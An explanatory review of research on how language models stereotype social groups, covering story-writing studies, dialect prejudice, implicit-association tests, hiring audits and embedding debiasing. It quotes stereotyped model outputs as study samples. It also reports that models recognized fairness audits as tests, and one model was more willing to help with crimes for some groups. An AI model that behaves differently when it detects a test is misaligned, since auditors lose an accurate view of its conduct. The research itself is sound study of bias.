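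Researchers can test whether a model applies a stereotype by giving it a task that does not ask for an opinion of a group, even if it may not make sense to ask which view the model really holds. Writing stories is one such task, but the stories that Ostrow and Lopez collected are ambiguous evidence. A story about villagers who persecute a bisexual woman, for example, may portray prejudice in order to condemn it. Such plots are a sign of a stereotype when they recur for some groups and not for others.

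The choices in the Chinese study are stronger evidence. The education and social tasks did not ask what society thinks, and the prompts stated that the candidates were otherwise the same, so a model that had learned the stereotypes but did not apply them would have had no reason to favor any region. The models tended to choose candidates from richer regions in these tasks, even when choosing a partner or someone to trust, although they had rated people from those regions as slightly less warm. The BIAS map predicts something similar for people.

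However, the models had to pick someone. A recruiter who must choose between identical applicants may fall back on a stereotype she would otherwise ignore. Di and colleagues could have tested this by adding a "no difference" option. If a model still chose the applicant from Shanghai over the one from Tibet, it would be hard to argue that it was only reproducing other people's views.

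## How models portray subordinate groups in open-ended writing

A model writing a story about a nurse can make her any age, race or class, and can vary these from one story to the next. If the same groups keep getting the same traits and roles over thousands of stories, the reason cannot be a forced choice, as it could be when a model has to choose between two identical applicants.

### Marked identities

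Linguists call a group "marked" if writers usually mention its members' identity, unlike default groups such as White people and men. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) tested whether models describe marked groups differently even when the prompt names everyone's identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 descriptions of people from five racial or ethnic groups and three genders, in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

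They then looked for words that were unusually common in the descriptions of each marked group. Suppose "petite" accounts for 20 of every 10,000 words about Asian women and 2 of every 10,000 words about White people. The log-odds ratio compares the two:

log-odds ratio = ln [ (20 / 9,980) / (2 / 9,998) ] ≈ 2.3

Dividing this by its standard error gives a z-score, which is low when a difference rests on only a few uses of a word. If each set of descriptions contained exactly 10,000 words, the z-score would be about 3.1. (Cheng and colleagues also adjusted for how common each word was overall.) A word had to score above 1.96 against both the descriptions of White people and those of men to count as distinctive of Asian women. These are some of the words that set each group apart:

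| Group | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| White people | blue, blonde, freckles |
| Black women | strength, resilience, crown |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky |
| Middle Eastern women | modest, hijab, intricate |
| Latina women | vibrant, curves, rhythm |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, expectations |

Some of these differences are harmless because they reflect real ones, such as blonde hair being more common among White people than Asian people. Others are stereotypes, such as portraying Asian women as delicate, or focusing on gender norms when writing about nonbinary people, who presumably have other interests.

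Almost all the words are pleasant. On a scale from −1 to 1, the descriptions averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, so a filter for insults would have found very little. Cheng and colleagues argue that the compliments still do harm because they repeat old tropes, such as the sensual Latina and the docile Asian woman, and because constant praise for Black women's resilience makes the hardship behind it seem normal. This is plausible and close to Fiske's view of flattering stereotypes, but the study did not measure how the descriptions affect readers.

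The models' descriptions also contained more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than people's descriptions did. Earlier researchers had collected the human descriptions by asking White and Black Americans to describe themselves and to imagine being of the other race. The models used only the nicer words on the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy" or "criminal". GPT-3.5 used the words listed as stereotypes of Black people more often when describing White people than Black people, so word lists like this can be misleading.

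Post-training may explain the friendly tone. Cheng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in its published instructions for rating an earlier model's answers, told raters to check whether an answer denigrated a protected group. An answer containing a flattering stereotype would pass that check. Some of the compliments look like overcorrection. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" only of Black people.

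*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) later tested five models and found more of these distinctive words in descriptions of nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters than in descriptions of others. The models also wrote up to 10.5% of the descriptions of Hispanic characters in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

### Who helps and who needs help

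Few people who ask a chatbot for a story specify the characters' race, so Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, used prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. In 2023 they collected 500,000 stories about school, work and personal relationships from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. In half of the prompts, the characters had equal standing, as when two partners go on a date. In the other half, one character had power over another or the means to help them, as when a star student mentors a struggling one.

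When the characters were equals, between 71% and 84% of them were White, judging by their names, depending on the model and setting. Other groups appeared far more often once a story needed someone to be helped. Shieh and colleagues measured this with a subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = P(group | subordinate role) / P(group | dominant role)

A ratio of 1 means that a group is equally common in both roles. The same calculation works for a single name. The five models wrote 75,000 stories with a star student and a struggling one. Juan was the struggling student 2,213 times and the star 12 times. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio of about 184. John was the struggling student 3,005 times and the star 5,239 times, so his ratio is 0.57.

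The largest ratios are less precise than they look. Ahmed was the struggling student 134 times and never the star, so his ratio is infinite unless researchers add a small number to each count. Shieh and colleagues report a ratio of 1,308.6 for Latino male students in Claude 2.0's stories. These characters were almost never the star student, but a few more stories could have changed the ratio greatly.

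There were exceptions to the pattern. PaLM 2 often named the star student Amari, a mostly Black name, which appeared 1,251 times in that role and twice as the struggling student. Women in general were more often the star at school but the subordinate at work.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the result. In the examples Shieh and colleagues give, only the powerful character is called "American", as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A model might make the second character foreign for contrast. That would still mean the model associates "American" with being White, but moving the word to the other character would show how much of the effect depends on it.

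Inferring race from names adds more uncertainty. Shieh and colleagues used the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters to estimate how likely each first name was to belong to each group. About 72% of the Marias were Latino, so each Maria in a story counted as 0.72 of a Latino character. Florida's voters are not typical of the country, and the records had no category for Middle Eastern people and did not separate Pacific Islanders from Asians. For those two groups, the researchers used the names and countries of people on Wikipedia, although nationality is a poor guide to race. The estimates are a better guide to the race an American reader would assume for a character, because they do not reveal which race, if any, the model had associated with it.

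Shieh and colleagues identify "perpetual foreigner" and "white savior" stereotypes in stories written by language models. In one by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. In one by PaLM 2, Priya is a new employee from India who is grateful for John's help in adjusting to American work culture. "Inuit" appeared only 13 times in the stories they examined, and in 12 of those cases the character was a sick patient.

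Models can also make someone seem less powerful without changing the person's job. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) measured how much texts portray people as taking charge rather than caring for others. When ChatGPT and Llama 3 wrote reviews of professors, they used the least take-charge language for Black women. According to the study, students also give real Black professors more negative reviews, so the models may have learned the difference from reviews written by people.

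### Are subordinate groups portrayed as more alike?

Psychologists found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Later studies found that people in subordinate groups often see their own group as the more uniform one, so these perceptions seem to depend on power as well as group membership.

Fiske's 1993 theory explains part of the pattern, since people who pay little attention to their subordinates will notice few differences between them. It is less able to explain why subordinates, who know one another as individuals, would see their own group as uniform. The perception that subordinates are alike may also be partly accurate, because Ana Guinote and colleagues reported evidence in 2002 that more powerful groups really are more varied.

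Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested ChatGPT for this homogeneity bias. They asked GPT-3.5 for 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, such as stories and biographies, about men and women from four racial groups. They turned each text into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt. Each prompt had 500 texts, or 124,750 pairs. In one very similar pair, both stories about African American men began "In a world divided by prejudice".

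Texts about African Americans were on average 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. These differences are modest, since a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans only about 60% of the time. The difference between women and men was tiny, at 0.037 standard deviations, and among White and Asian Americans its direction depended on which software produced the embeddings.

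ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the characters belonged to racial minorities, which partly explained why those texts were more similar to one another. But they were still more similar when Lee and colleagues compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things. They suggest this could be because the training data contains less text about subordinate groups or, following Fiske, because the text reflects the views of dominant groups that stereotype them.

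Marking is a third possible explanation. "Asian American" suggests an obvious subject to a model, while "White American" suggests so little that the model may write about almost anything. Lee and colleagues argue instead that "White American" is an unusual label and should narrow the texts about that group, which would make the study's estimate too low. They did not test either possibility.

In 2025 Lee and Jeon found the same bias in models that process images as well as text. The bias also varied with how typical the people in the pictures looked for their racial group.

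Lee had already raised doubts about the text results in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (July 2024). This time GPT-4 answered with a word or a short phrase, so Lee could measure the chance that two random answers would differ, without using embeddings. Across five studies, small changes to the prompts greatly changed the results, and the paper suggests that the earlier bias may have come from the embedding software instead of ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues had tried seven versions of that software, which all agreed about race, but all seven could share a bias. Short answers may also miss similarities that only appear in whole sentences.

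Models also portray members of dominant groups as too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compared people's answers with those of four models playing people with the same identities. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five options. The evidence that models portray people in general as too alike is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do this more to subordinate groups.

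### StereoTales: 650,000 stories in ten languages

Most of these studies used models from 2023 and tested them only in English. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models current in spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giskard AI, which sells AI testing, led the work and employs six of the seven authors. The company has a commercial interest in showing that older tests miss problems, although it has released the stories and code for others to check.

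Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as "Jewish" or "low income", and one situation, such as playing chess or going to a job interview. With 79 traits and 36 situations, each of the 23 models tested wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, and together they wrote about 650,000. The prompt asked for details about the character's background but left the model to choose them. Three small models, two of them among the 23, then labeled the character's age, religion, job and other traits, using "unknown" if they disagreed with each other or found no evidence. In a check of 30 English and French stories, their labels contradicted a human reader's on 4.8% of the traits.

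To find associations, the researchers first tested whether one kind of trait, such as profession, depended on another, such as religion. If it did, they looked for the particular pairs responsible and calculated the lift of each:

lift = P(added trait | trait in the prompt) / P(added trait)

Suppose 20% of a model's Jewish characters work in business, finance or law, compared with 8% of all the characters whose religion the prompt specified. The lift is 20/8, or 2.5. The researchers kept a pair if its lift was at least 2 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. This left 1,580 associations.

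Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the UK to judge which associations were harmful. About eight people rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and it counted as harmful if their median answer was at least "agree". Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones. Anthropic's models produced between 21 and 38 harmful associations, even though Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, an older test of stereotyping in single questions. More capable models tended to produce slightly more harmful associations, but the correlation was weak.

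These are some of the associations that the raters considered harmful:

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models (of 23) | Did raters think it common in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | Yes |
| Nonbinary | Job in the arts | 23 | Yes |
| Poor health | Disability | 23 | Yes |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | Yes |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | No |
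| Woman | Administrative job | 3 | Yes |

Not every association on the list is a clear stereotype. The link between Jews and finance is an old antisemitic one, but a story in which someone in poor health has a disability hardly stereotypes anyone. The counts are therefore better for showing that harmful associations persist than for ranking models, especially because so few people judged each association. The test also ignores the plot, so it does not distinguish stories that endorse a stereotype from stories that criticize it.

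Most of the harmful associations that Le Jeune and colleagues report appeared in fewer than half of the models. The share that appeared in at least half was 25% according to the main text, or 20% according to an appendix. Le Jeune and colleagues describe the harmful associations as largely shared between models, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. They attribute the sharing to similar training data and post-training.

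The harmful associations depended heavily on the language of the prompt. About half the time, a model that produced a harmful association did so in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A few associations appeared in all ten languages, including the one between women and administrative jobs.

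Who counts as subordinate varies between societies, so the researchers also listed the dominant groups and protected minorities for each language. In most of the significant comparisons, prompts in a language produced fewer harmful associations about its dominant groups and more about its minorities. Christians were the main exception, with more harmful associations in languages where they are the majority. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that in English, for example, the word "Christian" led models to write about working-class immigrants from Latin America. The British raters may have missed stereotypes familiar only elsewhere, so the true number of harmful associations in other languages could be higher.

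Finally, the researchers compared three versions of the prompt on a smaller set of stories. Adding a request for "fairness and objectivity" left the number of harmful associations at 94. Telling models not to rely on stereotypes reduced it to 81, but this drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The same instruction reduced associations of all kinds from 393 to 327, which was significant. Since harmful associations fell by 14% and all associations by 17%, the instruction seems to have made the characters less predictable in general, rather than reducing stereotypes in particular.

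### AI companions with a race

Some chatbots play the same character for months. In 2023 Meta introduced Liv, an AI profile described as a "proud Black queer momma of two". The character talked about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta later removed the profile.

In *Stereotypically Yours* (September 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues studied AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. They cite Fiske's 1993 article for the idea that stereotypes strengthen one group's power over another by limiting the other group's options. They had three small models answer questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness while playing characters of different races, genders, incomes and ages. The questionnaires measured how the models rated their characters, which may differ from how the characters would behave in conversation.

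All three models portrayed Asian men as more submissive than White men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80. Mistral's model also portrayed Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men as more aggressive than White men, by 21 to 33 points on a scale from 29 to 145. Alibaba's Qwen showed a smaller gap in aggression, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no reliable one. Income had a more consistent effect than race. In every model, poorer characters were more aggressive and more submissive than middle-income ones. GPT-5-nano's developers may therefore have reduced racial stereotypes but not class stereotypes.

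Wang and colleagues also had 12 users of AI companions choose a race for a chatbot and talk to two versions of it. One mentioned its race, while the other had instructions not to claim any. Nearly everyone preferred the second, yet some thought it played the chosen race better. Some participants wanted companions of different races to be recognizably different, and one worried that they would be hard to tell apart without some stereotyping. A developer who relied on user satisfaction might therefore leave some stereotypes in place.

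### How far the portrayals fit Fiske and Collins

Some of the portrayals resemble the combinations of warmth and competence in Fiske's surveys. Grateful Priya, who needs John's help, is warm but not very competent, and the BIAS map predicts that people will actively help those they see this way. Ostrow and Lopez found stories about women with an "ability to heal others" and about a man who grew "stronger and more confident" through rock climbing, which fits the traditional stereotype of women as warm and men as competent. The poor companions, who are both aggressive and submissive, come close to the group seen as neither warm nor competent in Fiske's surveys.

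The fit is worse for Asian people, whom Fiske's participants rated as competent but not especially warm. The models' petite, delicate Asian women and submissive Asian men do not match that stereotype. The 2021 proposal that separates ability from assertiveness fits these portrayals better, because it allows a group to seem able but unassertive. StereoTales found a link between Jewish characters and finance, which matches the "competent" half of the "competent but cold" stereotype, but it did not measure whether those characters were cold.

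The models described Black women as strong and resilient but rarely called White men resilient, so this praise sets Black women apart. Scores on Fiske's two dimensions could miss this difference, because Black women described this way might score well on both, as dominant groups do.

Collins's controlling images fit this theme better, though not exactly. Her matriarch is also a strong Black woman, but people blame her for her strength, whereas GPT-4's writing presents it as admirable. The jezebel's sexuality appears more clearly in the descriptions of Latina women, which mention their "curves", than in those of Black women. The closest match to the welfare mother in Shieh and colleagues' examples is Jamal, a jobless father of three who depends on a social worker called Sara. Claude 2.0 portrays him sympathetically and never calls him lazy, but his only role is to be amazed at Sara's persistence.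 Post-training may have removed the insults from such images but left the characters in subordinate roles.

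## How trait associations affect models' judgements of people

A model that portrays a character named Jamal as a jobless father in need of help might also treat a real person named Jamal differently when he applies for a job or asks it a question. In the surveys behind the BIAS map, stereotypes predicted how respondents expected groups to be treated. Researchers need indirect methods to find out whether stereotypes also affect how models treat people, because developers train models not to insult anyone.

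### Why post-training can leave indirect effects

Suppose a model recommends a job as a security guard to a man who writes in African American English, and a job as a teacher to a man who writes the same message in Standardized American English. Neither suggestion is insulting, and the bias appears only when someone compares the two. The people who rank answers during post-training can easily spot a statement like "Black people are lazy", but they can't notice this bias because they see alternative answers to a single message.

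*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar explanation. Developers know about openly racist text and try to remove it, but the usual post-training examples don't teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

The scoring models that guide post-training can also favor stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* reports that seven open scoring models, all now fairly old, showed signs of preferring stereotyped answers, although they did not all favor the same stereotypes.

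### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues asked models what the writer of a tweet was like, without mentioning race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standardized American English. For example, one tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", which became "I am so happy when I wake up" in translation. The model completed a sentence about what a person who says this "tends to be", and the researchers compared the probability of each trait after the two versions. The traits came from the checklist that Katz and Braly used in 1933.

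Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five traits that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five that students chose most often for Black Americans in 1933. Across the models, the associations matched people's answers from 1933 most closely, and the match weakened with each later survey. When the researchers asked the models openly about African Americans, the answers were closest to those people gave in 2012.

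To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. These are the average ratings of the models' top traits, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| How the model judged people | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice about dialect.

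When the same method was used to test decisions, the models tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of Standardized American English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of a job's association with one dialect over the other accounted for about 19% of the variation in job prestige. The models also judged speakers of African American English to have lower IQs, as Fiske's theory would predict for speakers of a low-status dialect.

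In an imaginary trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was not. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was not. A real court would not decide a case on a tweet alone, and the models could not answer that the tweet proved nothing. The trials therefore show that dialect can influence a model's choice, but they don't show how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

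Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in people. But Katz and Braly asked students about a named group, while the models judged individual writers by their dialect. People who read the same tweets might have been just as harsh. In an earlier experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi was more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English.

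Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated the test on three newer small models, with 15 pairs of sentences. These are some of the answers, out of 15 for each dialect:

| Answer | Dialect | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lazy" | African American | 10 | 14 | 8 |
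| "Lazy" | Standardized | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Janitor, not software engineer | African American | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Janitor, not software engineer | Standardized | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Would trust with an important task | African American | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Would trust with an important task | Standardized | 4 | 11 | 8 |

They also tried a group of three agents, in which one answered, another criticized the answer and a third revised it. A separate model scored the answers for bias from 1 to 10, and the gap between the dialects shrank in all three models. In Claude, it fell from 2.03 points to 0.38. This arrangement is a checking procedure, so the result is only weak evidence of how agents with separate jobs would treat people.

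The sentence pairs are a weakness. "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word. In another pair, both versions contain "ain't" and differ only by a missing "g". The results suggest that dialect still affects some newer models, but 15 pairs like these can't show how large the effect is.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

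The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into categories. If someone is faster when "women" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career", psychologists infer a stronger association between women and family. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted this for models by having them pair words instead. For example, a model might get a mixed list of 14 words about weddings and offices and have to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is:

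bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

If Julia gets six wedding words and one office word, and Ben gets the reverse, the bias is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71. An even split gives 0.

GPT-4 showed almost no bias on standard benchmarks. When a BBQ question didn't give enough information to answer, the model said so 98% of the time. But in one word-pairing test, it put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

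The researchers then tested the decisions models make about people. GPT-4 disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it tended to suggest that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. When GPT-4 did the word association and decision tests in a single prompt, the odds of a decision against the marginalized group were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in word bias.

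This is fairly direct evidence that a model's associations correlate with how it treats people, but the design probably strengthened the link. GPT-4 made each decision just after writing its word pairs, and the decision used similar words, so it may only reflect consistency with those pairs. GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time. For example, it endorsed female students studying science nearly as often as female students studying humanities (91% against 100%). The bias in paired choices still matters because employers compare applicants.

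In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt the most striking results about race. They compared Llama 3 70B with and without post-training. Post-training cut agreement with openly stated stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share of pairings that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4% (chance would give 50%).

Sun and colleagues argue that post-training made the model read "black" as a color, so it did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. Their tests of a smaller Llama model's internal calculations supported this. When they replaced the model's representation of "black" and "white" with one taken from a prompt about race, the biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

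The same explanation weakens the evidence of racial bias. A model that pairs the color black with "agony" may have learned this from phrases such as "a black mood", which don't describe people. When tested with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained 70B model linked the Black names with negative words 38.5% of the time, which is less than chance. Bai and colleagues also found smaller biases for African names than for the word "black". This problem doesn't affect their results about Julia and Ben.

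Later models still show these associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated 15 of the word tests on models from four developers. The average bias ranged from 0.41 to 0.59 when the models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced it to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1 but made almost no difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average bias of 0.38 on a medical version of the test. Bias about socioeconomic status (0.56) was nearly as strong as bias about race (0.61).

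### Impressions of the person writing

A chatbot could also treat its users differently depending on how they write. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for signs of warmth and competence judgments inside three small open models.

The researchers first had each model invent about 275,000 messages from users with particular traits. For a caring but unintelligent user, one model wrote "hey i dont no alot bout computors". They then fed the messages back into the model, recorded the numbers in each layer, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the supposed writer was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The best probes were right about 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence.

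Asking the models directly was much less informative. When a model had to give its impression of "me", its answer matched the intended trait only about half the time, mainly because it nearly always chose "warm" or "competent". Versions without post-training did not necessarily flatter the user like this, so post-training may have taught the models to give polite answers that hide the distinction.

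Deas and McKeown then applied the probes to 2,000 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Writers who scored higher on warmth and competence got replies that a larger model rated as better. Those who scored higher on competence also got replies with fewer hedging words, which express uncertainty. Allowing for length, a message with the highest possible competence score would get between a third and a half as many hedging words as one with the lowest.

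The probes also rated tweets in African American Language as less competent, and slightly less warm, than versions with the same meaning in White Mainstream English. Speakers of African American Language might get worse answers as a result, but the study doesn't establish this. A clear question is easier to answer well than a confused one, regardless of the model's impression of the user. The competence probe may also partly detect informal spelling, which was common in the messages the models generated for incompetent users. Changing the model's internal impression of the user while keeping the message the same would show whether that impression affects the reply.

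*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to help with crimes when the user was from a group that its written reasoning portrayed as low in warmth or competence.

### Audits of hiring, lending and medical triage

Hiring audits give models more realistic applications than a single sentence about the applicant, and change only the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, which was typically White in one and typically Black in the other.

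Only pairs that get different decisions affect the gap. GPT-3.5 called back only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Newer models gave very different results:

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
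|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White names, and nine favored Black names, though two of those nine results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favored women. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from before 2024, so it alone represents the older generation.

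The average gap can also be small even when many decisions depend on the applicant's name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in about 15% of the pairs, favoring the Black applicant in roughly 2,180 and the White applicant in roughly 1,460.

The most recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less effect of race. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients. The models rated each person, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked people in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White people and other groups was significant after correction. Being listed first improved a person's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any measured effect of race.

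Models might behave well because they recognize an audit. When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equally every time and usually described the request afterwards as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also varied the applicants' qualifications. The models then identified the request as such a test, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no detectable racial bias. The hiring data were good enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the biggest racial penalty in an earlier study of charity, but the lending and triage data were not.

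These results are compatible with those of Hofmann and colleagues, because the audits signaled race through names rather than dialect. A name like DeShawn is a familiar sign of race, and post-training may have taught models to be careful with it. To test this, researchers would have to vary names and dialect separately in the same applications, using current models.

### When models favor members of subordinate groups

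Gao and colleagues found that models favored Black applicants and women for jobs, which models would not do if they simply copied society's stereotypes. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models also preferred women across 70 professions.

The most likely cause is post-training that overcorrects for well-known prejudices. If so, less familiar prejudices should survive, and some evidence suggests they do. In *FairCoder* (2025), models wrote code to assess applicants. Most models preferred Hispanic candidates for college, but all gave lower scores to students whose parents lacked advanced degrees. Most also preferred younger job applicants, and Bai and colleagues likewise found decisions against older managers. So post-training may have changed how models treat race and gender more than how they treat class and age.

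Pity is another possible explanation in some settings. In the charity study, models rated appeals from minority claimants more favorably when they considered the appeals one at a time. This result would fit the BIAS map, but pity is unlikely to help job applicants.

The direction can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and found that "agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as independence and drive, lowered the scores of female candidates. "Communal" wording, which stresses cooperation and care, partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at excluding certain groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates. An audit that used only neutral advertisements would miss the penalty for women, which resembles the difficulty Ann Hopkins faced in a job that called for forcefulness.

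### Constructed tests and deployed systems

All these experiments, including those that used real job advertisements or real users' messages, are constructed tests in which nobody got or lost a job. An employer's system might combine a model's score with other software, show it to a recruiter or ignore it for some applicants, and any of these could change the effect of a bias. Dialect may matter little in a polished résumé but more in a chat interview or in the social media posts that some screening systems analyze.

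The clearest case involving deployed software is a lawsuit against Workday, whose screening tools almost all Fortune 500 companies use. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true. Audits of general-purpose chatbots cannot settle this either, since Workday's tools may work quite differently.

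Human recruiters are also far from neutral. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reviews research which found that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages from recruiters on real hiring platforms. A model that ignores names could therefore be an improvement for some applicants, even if it still marks others down for their age or the way they write. To test this, researchers would need employers' records of who applied, what the software recommended and whom the recruiters then contacted.

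## What reduces stereotyped associations in models

Developers mostly correct the prejudices they already know about. If stereotypes of very different groups all draw on warmth and competence, as Fiske's theory proposes, developers could weaken those two associations for every group at once, including groups nobody thought to list.

### Removing a direction from word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected word embeddings for one kind of bias at a time. They used the difference between the vectors for words such as "he" and "she" as a gender direction, then removed the component along that direction from the vectors for words such as "nurse". Correcting for race or age requires another list of word pairs and another direction, and someone has to choose which groups to correct for.

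Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, replaced these lists with 15 pairs of words for warmth, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", and 15 for competence, such as "able" and "unable". They calculated the difference between the two embeddings in each pair and looked for the direction that best summarized these differences. The simplest way to remove a direction is linear projection:

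w′ = w − ⟨w, v⟩v

Here w is a word's embedding, v is the unwanted direction (scaled to length 1), and ⟨w, v⟩ measures how far w lies along v.

Suppose the warmth direction is (0.6, 0.8) and "grandmother" is (3, 1). Then ⟨w, v⟩ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the corrected embedding is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). If "banker" is (1, −2), its ⟨w, v⟩ is −1 and its corrected embedding is (1.6, −1.2). Both words now have a warmth of zero. They also point in the same direction, but only because removing warmth from a two-dimensional embedding leaves one dimension. A 300-dimensional embedding would still have 298 dimensions after removing both warmth and competence.

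To test for bias, Omrani and colleagues ranked professions by their similarity to words for men and again by their similarity to words for women, then did the same for race and age. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match:

| Correction | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Linear projection, the group's own direction | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Linear projection, warmth and competence | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
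| Partial projection, the group's own direction | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Partial projection, warmth and competence | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

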